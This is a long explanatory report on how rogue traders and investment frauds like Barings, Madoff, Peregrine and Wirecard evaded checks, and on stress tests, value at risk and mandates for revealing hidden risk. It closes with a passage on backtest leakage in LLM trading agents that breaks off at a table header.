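The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. It found that traders could record a trade with an internal counterparty without giving enough detail for anyone to check it. The desk had also asked the back office to suspend $1.6 billion of profits and losses from its reports, and the staff agreed without challenging the request. Many of them thought their main job was to help the traders.

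| Trader and bank | Duration | Loss | Method | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson, Barings | 1992 to February 1995 | £927 million, including closing costs | Hidden account and false prices | Nobody independent compared his reports with the exchange's records |
| Rusnak, Allfirst | About 1997 to February 2002 | $691.2 million | Invented pairs of options | The back office didn't call the supposed counterparties |
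| Kerviel, Société Générale | 2005 to January 2008 | €4.9 billion | Invented trades, cancelled before confirmation | Nobody reviewed cancelled or delayed trades |
| Adoboli, UBS | 2008 to September 2011 | $2.3 billion | Invented trades with late settlement dates | The back office accepted incomplete trades and his explanations |

### What confirmation can't catch

A simple check, such as comparing an exchange statement with the books or calling the other bank, could have exposed the false records in all four cases. Once the invented trades are removed, a clerk can also see whether the real ones are within the trader's limits. Kerviel's final position was about 390 times the €125 million limit for his whole desk.

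But confirmation wouldn't have shown that the real trades were dangerous. Leeson's straddles were genuine contracts on public exchanges. If Barings had authorized them, every one could have passed every check, and the Kobe earthquake would still have caused a huge loss. At the end of 2007, about three weeks before the disaster, an accurate account of Kerviel's trading would have shown a profit of €1.5 billion.

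Rusnak's five genuine options are a less obvious example. The banks that bought them would have confirmed them, and Allfirst received the $300 million. Nobody would have seen that he was borrowing to cover his losses without asking why a small trading desk needed so much cash. Rusnak did little to hide the borrowing, since he told one counterparty that he needed to "outsource our balance sheet funding".

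### Why profits discouraged questions

All four traders reported profits, and their managers were slow to question the profits. Barings believed that Leeson had made £28.5 million in 1994, when he had lost £185 million. At one point his supposedly low-risk arbitrage accounted for more than 60 percent of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue. The chairman, Peter Baring, found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Larger rivals could have made the same trades, so managers should have asked why only Barings was earning so much.

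Société Générale could have done a similar calculation. Kerviel declared €25 million of profit in 2007 from trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors later calculated that his authorised trading of this kind had made only about €3 million. At UBS, managers didn't investigate a large rise in the desk's profits that its end-of-day positions couldn't explain. An unexpected profit is as much a sign of an unknown position as an unexpected loss, but managers have much less reason to look for its cause.

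Profits also gave the traders power over the people who were supposed to check them. When Allfirst's back office questioned the forged confirmations, Rusnak threatened to resign, and his supervisor warned that losing Rusnak's profits would mean job cuts in the back office. Rusnak's bonus was 30 percent of whatever he made above five times his salary, but his supervisor's pay depended on the results of the whole bank. Greed for a share of the trading profits therefore doesn't fully explain why managers protected him. The supervisor also knew little about currencies and had made no effort to learn.

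### The controls that followed

The most basic remedy is to separate trading from settlement, a control the Barings inquiry called fundamental. Separate offices aren't enough if both report to someone responsible for trading profits, as they did at Allfirst. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group therefore recommended that the back office and risk staff report to senior management through a separate line. The two firms also wanted Allfirst to get market prices directly from an outside source and to have people outside the trading business calculate its daily profit.

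They recommended limits on gross as well as net positions. The trader with $1 billion of real futures and $1 billion of invented sales has a net position of zero but a gross position of $2 billion. A gross limit of $200 million would stop this trader even if nobody knew which half was fake. But honest arbitrage also needs large matched positions, so a low gross limit would prevent some legitimate business.

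Confirming every trade immediately, including those that involve no cash, leaves little time for an invented trade to go undetected. EU rules in force since 2013 set deadlines for confirming privately traded derivatives, counted from the trade date rather than a later start date. Société Générale's experience suggests that banks should also review cancelled trades, because a trader can delete an invented trade before it is due for confirmation.

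Compulsory holidays also help expose rogue traders, because a trader who invents trades has to keep replacing them. American banks already had a guideline that traders should stop trading for two weeks a year, but Allfirst let Rusnak trade from his computer while he was away. Kerviel's manager spoke to him four times about his reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanations.

Banks were slow to adopt some of these measures. *Rusnak lessons still unheeded* reported that, a year after Rusnak's fraud, bankers and advisory bodies said few concrete steps had followed. More recently, in November 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie £13 million after a metals trader, Travis Klein, recorded more than 400 fictitious trades to hide his losses. He did this for 20 months, until February 2022, by getting past three internal controls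 that the bank already knew were weak. Unwinding the trades cost Macquarie about $58 million.

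## Why did investment frauds survive checks that would have exposed them?

Rogue traders invent trades to deceive their employers. A broker or fund manager who owns the firm can do the same to clients. There is no head office to check the owner's work, so only auditors, regulators and clients can. In several of the largest frauds of this kind, the assets didn't exist, and one question to the bank or depository that supposedly held them would have exposed the fraud.

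Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker whose firm also managed clients' money, ran the most famous investment fraud. In December 2008 he confessed that the money-management business was a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The usual figure for its size, $65 billion, is the total balance shown on his clients' statements, including profits he had made up.

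### What Madoff claimed to be doing

Madoff said his strategy, which he called split-strike conversion, was to buy a basket of large American shares from the S&P 100 index, buy puts on the index and sell calls on it. Suppose a client has $100 of shares that move with the index, the strike price is 2 percent below the market for the puts and 2 percent above it for the calls, and selling the calls brings in just enough to pay for the puts. If the index falls by 10 percent, the shares lose $10 and the puts pay $8, so the client loses $2. If it rises by 10 percent, the client gains $2. If it moves by less than 2 percent in either direction, the client gains or loses the same percentage as the index.

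This is a real and fairly cautious strategy, but it can't produce steady gains. The client should lose money in almost every month the index falls, and it fell in many months even in the strong market of the 1990s. Yet a hedge fund manager complained to the SEC in 2003 that Madoff's strategy had shown no correlation with the share market in over ten years. To get such results, Madoff would have had to sell his shares before nearly every fall and buy them back afterwards, without other traders noticing billions of dollars of orders. In 2001, a trade journal had already remarked on this "astonishing ability to time the market".

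Madoff's supposed options trades were even less plausible. If the index is at 500, a single put on 100 units of it protects $50,000 of shares. Protecting $10 billion takes 200,000 puts, plus as many calls. In 2004, SEC examiners found emails in which employees of an investment firm had worked through this problem while reviewing their own Madoff investment. They concluded that he couldn't be trading the options on an exchange, where volume was too small, or privately, because nobody would take the other side. A bank that sold him the 200,000 puts would have owed him $1.8 billion if the index fell 20 percent.

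### The records the SEC didn't get

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) reports that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, testified to the Senate after his office had searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. Harry Markopolos, who had worked with options, sent versions of the most detailed complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business, but never verified his trading with an independent third party.

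The SEC first had a chance to expose Madoff in 1992, when it suspected one of his associates of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that the associate had placed all the money with Madoff. The SEC made sure the associate's customers got their money back but took no action against Madoff. The staff don't seem to have considered that Madoff might have repaid these customers with other clients' money, which a Ponzi scheme can do as long as its clients don't all withdraw at once. The staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the American central securities depository, but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.

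In December 2003 examiners in Washington drafted a letter asking the NASD, which then regulated American brokers, for independent data on Madoff's trades. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In May 2005 examiners in New York wrote to Barclays, which Madoff said cleared his trades in London. Barclays replied that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account but had no recent activity in it, and that a British affiliate also had a relationship with one of his companies. Nobody contacted the affiliate. The official who received the reply didn't follow it up, and the examiners working under him testified that they never saw it.

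The later investigation also failed to follow up. Its staff asked the NASD whether Madoff had any options positions on a certain date, heard that he had none, and took no further steps. In 2006 Madoff gave them his DTC account number. According to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*, he thought it was "the end, game over" because he was sure they would call DTC on Monday morning, but they didn't.

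The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports a check that the examiners had skipped. After Madoff confessed, the inspector general's consultants compared his paperwork with DTC's records. On 26 January 2005, the paperwork for one large client showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies. DTC's records showed that his firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many, and most of these probably belonged to its ordinary stockbroking business. The consultants also found that, for one day in March 2005, the statements for just two client funds showed trades in 12 times as many Oracle shares as his whole firm had reported trading in the American market.

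Some of his other claims would have been harder to disprove. He claimed that on certain days a client's entire portfolio was in US Treasury bills, which a broker can hold at many institutions, some of them abroad and outside the SEC's authority. He also told the New York examiners he had stopped using options in January 2004, although he was still sending one client confirmations of options trades in 2005. To avoid these difficulties, the examiners only had to check a day on which he claimed to own shares.

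Madoff's clients couldn't have checked his trades against the trading data, because only regulators and the market's own institutions had access to it. But clients could see that he had no independent custodian. His firm supposedly made the trades, held the shares and sent out the statements, so every document came from the firm being checked. Many private firms looked into him and concluded that investing would be unwise. Many didn't believe that such a simple strategy could produce his returns, and several also doubted that he could be trading so many options. These firms couldn't get the records to test their suspicions, and the SEC didn't ask for them, although it could have.

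### When the fraudster answers for the bank

Asking a bank to confirm a balance works only if the question reaches the bank. Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker, and had to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, stole the money and forged the bank statements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013) compares the balance in Peregrine's records with what the main account held:

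| Date | Peregrine's records | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | $207 million | Less than $10 million |
| March 2011 | $218 million | Less than $10 million |
| July 2012 | $225 million | About $5 million |

Peregrine's regulator, the National Futures Association (NFA), asked for confirmation in 2010 and 2011. It posted its requests to the address on a letter that seemed to come from the bank. The address was a post office box, which didn't look odd because banks often use one for this kind of paperwork, according to *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (Roth, 2012). Wasendorf, who controlled the box, filled in the forms, forged a signature and posted them back.

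Peregrine's outside auditor fell for the same trick. The CFTC (2013), the federal futures regulator, found that she had let the firm's accounting staff prepare the request and the envelope, and barred her from practising before it. Wasendorf wrote in his signed statement, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, that the forgeries had started nearly 20 years earlier.

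The forgeries ended because the NFA changed how it confirmed balances. During an examination in the summer of 2012, it told Peregrine that it would now confirm them electronically, directly with the bank. Wasendorf resisted, a source told Reuters in a story Fox Business carried as *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*. He gave his authorisation on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day. The NFA then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on the phone, and the manager said the account held about $5 million. Wasendorf was sentenced to 50 years in prison. Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) estimates that the electronic check costs less than a dollar a day, though the article draws on the founder of the company that sells it.

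Forged confirmations also hid the gap at Wirecard, a German payments company once worth more than €24 billion. In countries where Wirecard had no licence, other companies supposedly processed card payments on its behalf. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that three of these partners had provided half of Wirecard's sales and more than 90 percent of its profits in 2016 and early 2017. The proceeds were supposed to be in escrow accounts, first at OCBC Bank in Singapore and from 2019 at two banks in the Philippines.

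Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to clear up doubts about its accounts. Six months later, KPMG wrote in its *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) that it hadn't received the account statements or bank confirmations for 2016 to 2018, and that nearly all the documents it did have were electronic copies it couldn't authenticate. It concluded that it could not say whether the revenues existed. That was a proper conclusion for a forensic accountant, but an investor could reasonably have gone further, because a company with more than €1 billion in the bank can get the bank to confirm it in much less than six months.

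On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, had found "spurious balance confirmations" for €1.9 billion. The two Philippine banks said to hold the money couldn't match the account numbers to any account and publicly denied that Wirecard was a client (Philstar, 2020). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). The Financial Times reported that EY had for years accepted documents from Wirecard and the trustee without asking OCBC directly. Wirecard collapsed within a week of the announcement, and about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

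The banks took only a few days to establish that the €1.9 billion wasn't in the Philippines, but a Munich court has spent more than four years on who was responsible. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds without his knowledge, but even on his account the money wasn't there. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the trial had produced no sign that the business existed. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported in December that the verdict on Braun and two co-defendants is due on 14 January.

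### Pledging the same collateral twice

A bank's reply that it has no such account is close to conclusive, but a reply that the asset exists is weaker evidence because the owner may have promised the same asset to someone else.

Suppose a company owns $100 million of car loans and borrows $80 million against them. It then gives the same list of loans to a second lender and borrows another $80 million. Either lender can pick loans from the list at random, call the car buyers and find that every loan is genuine. To catch the fraud, somebody has to compare the two lists, for example by the cars' identification numbers, but neither lender normally sees the other's list. American lenders file public notices of their claims, but a notice can describe the collateral in general terms without listing each loan.

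Prosecutors say something like this happened at two American companies that failed in September 2025. One of them, Tricolor, sold used cars on credit and borrowed against its customers' loans. In December 2025 a federal indictment accused its founder, Daniel Chu, of fraud. It alleged that Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when it had only about $1.4 billion, by pledging some loans twice and changing the data on bad loans so that lenders would accept them. Two of the company's finance executives pleaded guilty.

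First Brands, a maker of car parts, raised cash by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to finance firms. Soon after it went bankrupt, its own advisers were investigating whether it had sold some invoices more than once. In January 2026 prosecutors charged its founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud. The allegations included inflating invoices and pledging the same collateral two or three times. Patrick James denied the charges. If the allegations are true, calling customers could have exposed an inflated invoice, but not a genuine one sold twice.

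### Statistical warning signs

Someone who can't get a fund's records can still look for odd patterns in its reported returns. In honest data, a monthly return of +0.1 percent should be about as common as one of −0.1 percent. *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (2009), by the economists Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool, combined the returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses.

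The most likely explanation for the shortage of small losses is that some managers turn them into small gains when they have to estimate what their assets are worth. The shortage disappeared in the three months before an audit and in funds whose assets are easy to price. If it came from managers' skill at avoiding small losses, it should have appeared there too.

In *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (2012), Bollen and Pool tested such warning signs on individual funds. The signs included too few losses, repeated identical returns, low correlation with other investments, and an uneven distribution of last digits, which is common when people make up numbers. Funds that had been charged with legal or regulatory violations set off the warnings more often than other funds did.

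Honest funds fail these checks too. A fund that holds loans to private companies may report very smooth returns because nobody trades the loans and their estimated value rarely changes. Others fail by chance. If an investor runs ten independent tests and each wrongly flags 5 percent of honest funds, about 40 percent of honest funds will fail at least one.

Fraud is also rare, so most alarms will be false even if the test is good. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 funds are frauds, and a test catches 8 of them but also flags 10 percent of the honest ones. It flags 107 funds, 99 of them honest. A flag alone is not enough evidence to accuse a manager. But asking 107 custodians to confirm what they hold is manageable, and their answers would be much stronger evidence than the test.

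### What the custodian's answer leaves open

Madoff could have been inventing his smooth returns or earning them by taking hidden tail risk. A call to DTC would have shown that the shares weren't there, without anyone having to judge his strategy.

The same call would have revealed very little to an investor in Structured Alpha, because its options were real. The custodian would have confirmed all the positions, and the investor might have felt safer. Since Madoff, investors have had good reason to insist on an independent custodian, but somebody still has to run a stress test to work out what those positions would lose in a crash.

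### Why nobody asked

Kotz didn't find corruption behind the SEC's failure. One SEC official later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz concluded that their relationship hadn't influenced the examinations. He also found no sign that senior officials had interfered.

Deference seems to have mattered more. Madoff had sat on SEC advisory committees, and many of the people examining him were junior. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told the senators the examiners were "too trusting" and that many of them didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. They caught him contradicting himself when he told them he had no advisory clients, then four, and then "closer to 15". But when something looked wrong, they usually asked Madoff about it and accepted his answer.

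They were also reluctant to ask anyone else. The Washington team had a list of his institutional clients but didn't contact them, possibly for fear of disrupting his business. The New York team thought they might be legally liable if they called the funds that had invested with him. These worries make some sense, since a call from a regulator can start a run on an honest firm. Asking DTC for position records would have avoided most of that risk.

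The examiners' instructions were also too narrow. The Washington and New York teams were both looking mainly for front-running, or trading ahead of clients' orders to profit from the price change. Front-running requires real trades, and Madoff's were fake. The later investigation spent most of its time on whether he should register as an investment adviser. The two examinations were open at the same time, but neither office knew about the other's until Madoff told one of the teams. Supervisors then moved the Washington team to another project, and it never finished the examination.

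Peregrine's regulator, the NFA, had a similar problem with procedure. Finance Magnates' *NFA Ignores Independent Audit Criticism and Pats Themselves On The Back* reported that a review commissioned by the NFA found its auditors had competently carried out the required steps. The review also recommended more "professional skepticism", according to FindKnowDo's *National Futures Association Adopts Recommendations as to its Audits*. The steps included getting a confirmation from the bank, and the auditors had a signed form that looked like one.

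Inexperience is another explanation, because even a simple check requires knowing where to look. A clerk can see that 90,200 is less than 35,682,300, but first has to know that DTC keeps a daily record of each broker's holdings and that genuine purchases for Madoff's clients would appear there. The SEC had staff who specialised in investment advisers and would have known to verify who held the assets, but neither of the teams it sent included any of them. Those teams didn't understand how Madoff's trades were supposed to settle. They noticed that his settlement dates didn't fit the normal three-day cycle but never found out why.

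The SEC's examinations made the fraud worse. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined him, and some invested because it had found nothing. They assumed that the examiners had verified his trades with an independent third party. The examiners had not, although checking one stock on one day could have exposed him. The inspector general's review recommended that examiners verify at least a sample of trades or balances with independent third parties whenever someone specifically alleges fraud, and the SEC's examination office agreed.

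## What evidence beyond past returns reveals hidden risk?

Once a custodian has confirmed a list of positions, a client can calculate how much those positions would lose in a crash. Lo published enough detail about Capital Decimation Partners, his hypothetical option-selling fund, for anyone to try this calculation. In its first trade, in December 1991, the fund had $10 million of capital and sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360, when the index stood at 387.04. Each put covered 100 units of the index.

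A 20 percent fall would take the index to 309.63, which is 50.37 below the strike. If the puts expired there, the fund would owe 50.37 × 100 × 2,300, or about $11.6 million. It had collected only $1.06 million in premiums, so it would lose $10.5 million, more than all its capital. This is a stress test, which revalues the current positions under a specified large market move. The client can repeat it for other falls:

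| Fall in the index by expiry | Gain or loss | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$1.1 million | +11% |
| 10% | −$1.6 million | −16% |
| 15% | −$6.1 million | −61% |
| 20% | −$10.5 million | −105% |
| 30% | −$19.4 million | −194% |

Eight years of excellent returns did not reveal the results in the last two rows. The test works because it doesn't need the probability of a crash, but somebody still has to decide how large a fall to test. The margin requirement Lo gives for this trade, $6,069,930, is exactly the loss from a 15 percent fall. The margin rule was in effect a stress test, but a mild one, since the index had fallen about 20 percent in a single day in 1987.

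The calculation is this easy only at expiry. If the index fell 20 percent the day after the sale, the puts would still have three months to run, and their price would depend on how volatile traders expected the market to be. With interest at 4 percent and no dividends, the standard option formula gives a price of about $48 if traders expect an annual standard deviation of 20 percent, and about $62 if they expect 50 percent. That difference changes the fund's result by $3.1 million, so whoever picks the assumption has a lot of influence. Here the choice hardly matters, because even the lower price wipes out nearly all the capital.

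A stress test can also test for the wrong event. Credit Suisse tested Archegos against a fall in the whole market, when the danger was a fall in a few stocks. A test of XIV that assumed a normal response to a 4 percent fall in stocks would have missed the forced buying that destroyed it.

### A fund that shows every holding

The usual stress test assumes that the positions stay the same. Lo invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, to show why this can be a mistake. It trades 500 securities, and its investors get a list of its holdings. He gives six months of weekly positions in one of them, a share called XYZ. These are some of the weeks:

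| Week | Price of XYZ | Shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | 7,057 |
| 2 | $40.25 | 5,850 |
| 3 | $36.50 | 33,013 |
| 6 | $37.00 | 24,320 |
| 7 | $39.875 | 5,843 |
| 25 | $40.125 | 2,140 |

The fund borrows money to buy more shares when the price falls, and sells them when it rises. This looks like an ordinary bet that the price will recover after it falls. The fund made about $67,000 over the six months because the price rebounded from $37 to $39.875 in one week.

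But the trades follow a formula that reproduces the gains and losses of somebody who has sold a two-year put on 10 million XYZ shares with a strike of $25. The fund uses delta hedging, which means holding just enough shares to match the change in the option's value when the share price moves slightly. At $40, the put's value barely changes with the share price, so the fund needs only a few thousand shares. It needs far more as the price approaches $25, and almost all 10 million if the price is below $25 when the two years are nearly over.

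Suppose the price drifts down to $20 over the two years. A stress test on the week-0 holding gives a loss of about $141,000 (7,057 × $20). A fund that kept following the formula would lose about $50 million, because the seller of the put would owe $5 on each of 10 million shares. Lo therefore warns that "total position transparency does not imply risk transparency".

An investor could still discover the formula by plotting the number of shares against the price, which would show the holding growing faster and faster as the price fell. But doing this for 500 securities, along with the fund's cash and borrowing, would take a specialist, and the manager could change the formula the next day. It would be simpler to ask in advance what the fund would hold if XYZ fell to $30 or $20, and to run the stress test on those holdings as well.

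A cap on the holding would be even simpler. The fund never held more than 33,013 shares of XYZ in those six months, so a limit of 40,000 would not have changed any trades. But it would have kept the loss below about $1.6 million if XYZ had fallen steadily, even to zero.

### Value at risk

Banks often summarise their market risk as value at risk, the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. If the one-day figure at the 95 percent level is $10 million, the bank should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one day in 20, but the figure doesn't measure how much more it could lose on those days.

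If returns follow the bell curve and average near zero, value at risk is 1.645 times the standard deviation. A $100 million portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent therefore has a value at risk of about $1.6 million. Many banks instead apply the market moves of the past few years to their current positions and find the loss that would have been exceeded on 5 percent of days. This is better than using the portfolio's own past returns, because it includes positions the bank bought yesterday. But it accounts for a crash only if one happened in those years.

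Value at risk calculated from Capital Decimation Partners' monthly returns up to July 1998 would have shown no loss, but the fund lost 18.3 percent the following month.

Lo also objects that value at risk mixes very different market conditions. A portfolio's value at risk for the next week might be $10 million overall, but $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5 percent or more and $1 million otherwise. An investor who owns a lot of shares elsewhere should care mostly about the $100 million, since it would come on top of other losses. The usual figure also doesn't account for the difficulty of selling in a crisis or for strategies whose positions change with the market, as his second fund's do.

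He still considers value at risk useful because it makes institutions think about risk with more discipline. Value at risk is a reasonable way to compare the ordinary daily risks of two trading desks, but a client who wants to know the risk of ruin needs a stress test.

### The London Whale

People who calculate risk figures can also make mistakes, and they are less likely to notice a mistake that is convenient. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Its positions were so large that other traders called the man who traded them the London Whale.

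In January 2012 the office's growing positions helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. The office thought the existing model overstated its risk, and one of its own specialists had built a new model. The bank adopted it at the end of the month, and the office's value at risk fell by about half.

Part of this improvement came from a spreadsheet error. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own inquiry found a formula that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8 percent. Every movement therefore looked half as large as it was, which lowered the bank's figure.

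The error seems to have been accidental. But if it had doubled the office's reported risk instead of halving it, the traders would probably have complained within days. The bank returned to the old model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes concerns that the model change had left investors without adequate information about the risks.

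Even the corrected value-at-risk figure was only about 2 percent of the eventual loss, though the comparison is a little unfair because the figure covered a single day and the loss built up over months. The size of the portfolio was a much clearer warning. A Senate inquiry found that it grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Somebody outside the office could have added up the contracts without a model of how prices move, and asked why a supposed hedge had tripled.

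### Getting the positions directly

All these calculations need an accurate list of positions. Structured Alpha's managers altered the risk reports and a position list before investors saw them, so it matters who supplies the data.

Large investors can solve this problem with a separately managed account. The client opens an account in its own name with a custodian it chooses, and lets the manager trade but not withdraw money. The custodian reports the positions directly to the client. The client can also dismiss the manager without waiting for a fund to return its cash. Madoff couldn't have run his scheme through accounts like these, because clients would have seen from the start that the shares were missing.

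This takes more money and staff than most people have. Some private derivatives may not appear in the custodian's records, so the client also needs statements from the counterparties. Selling puts through an account in the client's own name can also leave the client in debt, whereas an investor in a fund can normally lose only the money invested.

Many managers don't want competitors to see their positions, but Lo points out that institutions have a legal duty to understand what they buy. An independent firm can sometimes satisfy both by seeing the positions, running the stress tests and giving investors only the results. The investors then depend on that firm's competence and its choice of scenarios.

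### Derivatives that are too hard to check

Even an accurate list of positions and the full text of every contract may not reveal hidden risk. Arora, Barak and colleagues argue in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012) that a seller can build derivatives with flaws that no buyer has the computing power to find.

One paper begins with an imaginary contract that contains a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller knows the factors because he made the number by multiplying two smaller ones, which is easy. Nobody has a practical way to factor a number that long, so the buyer can read the whole contract and still not know what it is worth.

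Nobody sells this contract, but investors did buy huge amounts of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a claim on a pool of loans, such as mortgages. In a simplified version of the paper's model, each pool has 100 loans from different groups, such as risky mortgages in one state. Ordinary loans default half the time. Investors in a pool get a fixed payment unless more than 65 of its loans default. If all the loans are ordinary, the chance of losing the payment is less than 1 in 1,000.

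The seller also knows that some groups are "lemons", whose loans always default. If the seller spreads the lemons randomly, each pool gets only a few and nearly every pool still pays. But a pool with 40 lemons has about an 88 percent chance of not paying. The seller therefore benefits from concentrating the lemons in some pools and selling all the pools at the same price.

Buyers can see which groups each pool draws on, but not which groups are lemons, so they have to look for a set of pools that share more groups than chance would explain. Comparing pools two at a time catches a careless seller. If there are 4,000 groups, two random pools of 100 loans share 2.5 groups on average, so a pair that shares 15 looks suspicious. A more careful seller uses many pools and keeps the overlap between any two smaller. Testing every possible set of 100 groups would certainly find the overlap, but there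 are more than 10²⁰¹ such sets.

The paper measures the damage as a "lemon cost", the drop in the buyers' expected payments when the seller places the lemons as harmfully as possible. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 of these pools and scales the results so that the lemon cost is 100 when the seller sells the loans directly. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

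| What the buyer holds | Random pools | Rigged pools |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 100 | 100 |
| Claims that pay everything or nothing | 40 | 200 |
| Claims that lose a little with each extra default | 4 | 20 |

In the left-hand column, pooling protects buyers from a seller who knows more than they do, as economists usually expect. But a buyer who can't tell which column applies has to allow for the right-hand one, where an all-or-nothing claim is worse than buying the loans directly. The third type, which is closer to most real CDOs, still offers good protection, though much less than it seems to.

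The result depends on an unproven assumption that no efficient method can distinguish well-disguised rigged pools from random ones, a task computer scientists call the densest subgraph problem. Arora and colleagues chose their assumption to fit the best method then known, from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010), and acknowledge that a better method would reduce the possible damage.

Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* discusses an early objection, that computers solve many problems that are officially "hard". "Hard" often describes only a problem's worst case, and typical cases may be easy. According to the blog, the paper assumes that even typical rigged pools are hard to detect. This answers the objection, but it is a stronger assumption than worst-case hardness.

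A bigger weakness is how much the model differs from real markets. It treats loans in different groups as unrelated, while real sellers don't pool loans at random and often keep the riskiest claim themselves. Its formulas apply to very large numbers of pools, but a real buyer may face a problem small enough for a computer to solve. Arora and colleagues discuss most of these limitations and expect their theory to be difficult to test on historical data.

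According to *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010), sellers appear to have packed bad loans into CDOs without buyers' knowledge before the 2008 crisis. Rating agencies seem to have relied on simple simulations and never looked for rigged pools, so an ordinary search might have found some of them. The episode therefore doesn't show that a lack of computing power kept the rigging hidden.

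The same paper proposes requiring sellers to assign loans to pools according to certain mathematical patterns, so that no placement of the lemons can do much harm. The buyer then only needs to check that the seller followed the pattern, instead of searching for a hidden trap.

### Restricting what an agent may do

A client can use the same idea with a fund manager by setting a trading mandate, a written list of what the manager may trade and in what amounts. The client then checks whether the manager followed it, instead of trying to judge every trade.

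The wording of a ban matters. A ban on selling options would have stopped Lo's first fund but not his second, which gets the same result by trading shares. A ban on borrowing would have limited the second fund's losses to the money investors had put in, though the fund could still have lost all of it.

The mandate can also allow a risky trade but limit its size. For example, it could require that a 30 percent fall in the index by expiry cost the first fund no more than 20 percent of its capital. Each put the fund sold in December 1991 would lose $8,445 after such a fall, so the fund could sell 236 of them instead of 2,300. A clerk can check compliance with a list of the positions and a calculator.

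This safety lowers the client's returns. The premiums from that first sale fall from 10.6 percent of the fund's capital to 1.1 percent. If the puts really were overpriced, the client has given up about nine-tenths of a genuine profit. Buying insurance against large losses would restrict the manager less, but it can be very expensive. Lo calculates that for a fund with an annual standard deviation of 75 percent, insurance against losing more than 20 percent in a year would cost 15.4 percent of the fund's value.

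A limit is also useless if nobody checks it. Comparing the strikes of Structured Alpha's hedges with the promised strikes would have revealed in an afternoon that the fund had bought cheaper puts, but nobody had that job.

Still, that is far less work than deciding whether the managers were skilled, which can take decades of returns. A client without specialist staff is usually better off with a narrow mandate, even though it rules out some good managers, such as honest arbitrageurs who need large matched positions and investors who borrow in a crisis to buy what others are forced to sell. A large pension fund with its own options experts can give such managers more freedom, as long as the experts get the positions from the custodian and keep testing them.

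## What follows when AI systems trade, pay or delegate financial work?

Most AI traders are programs that collect prices and news, use a language model to decide what to buy or sell, and send the orders to a broker. Many published AI traders beat the market, but usually in a backtest, which calculates what the program would have earned at past prices. A program can look skilled in a backtest because it used information that wasn't available at the time of the trade.

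Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows how a backtest can make a losing trading rule look profitable. The rule buys a company's shares for a day after good news and bets against them after bad news. On data from 2026, it gains 0.32 percent per trade if the backtest matches headlines to prices by date, because it can then use an evening headline to trade at that afternoon's closing price. If the rule has to wait for the next morning's opening price, it loses 0.07 percent.

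The model may also have memorized how prices moved during the period. Without giving it any data, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and it got the direction right 75 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53 percent of the time.

Wang's benchmark shows an agent each headline only after its publication, fills orders at the next day's opening price and charges trading costs. It replays three periods, both with real names and with names and dates hidden. To look for leaks, it reruns the recorded decisions in copies of the market where everything after a certain day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, information from the future must have got in. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can trade 56 large American shares once every five trading days, without borrowing.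 These are the returns with names hidden:

| | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
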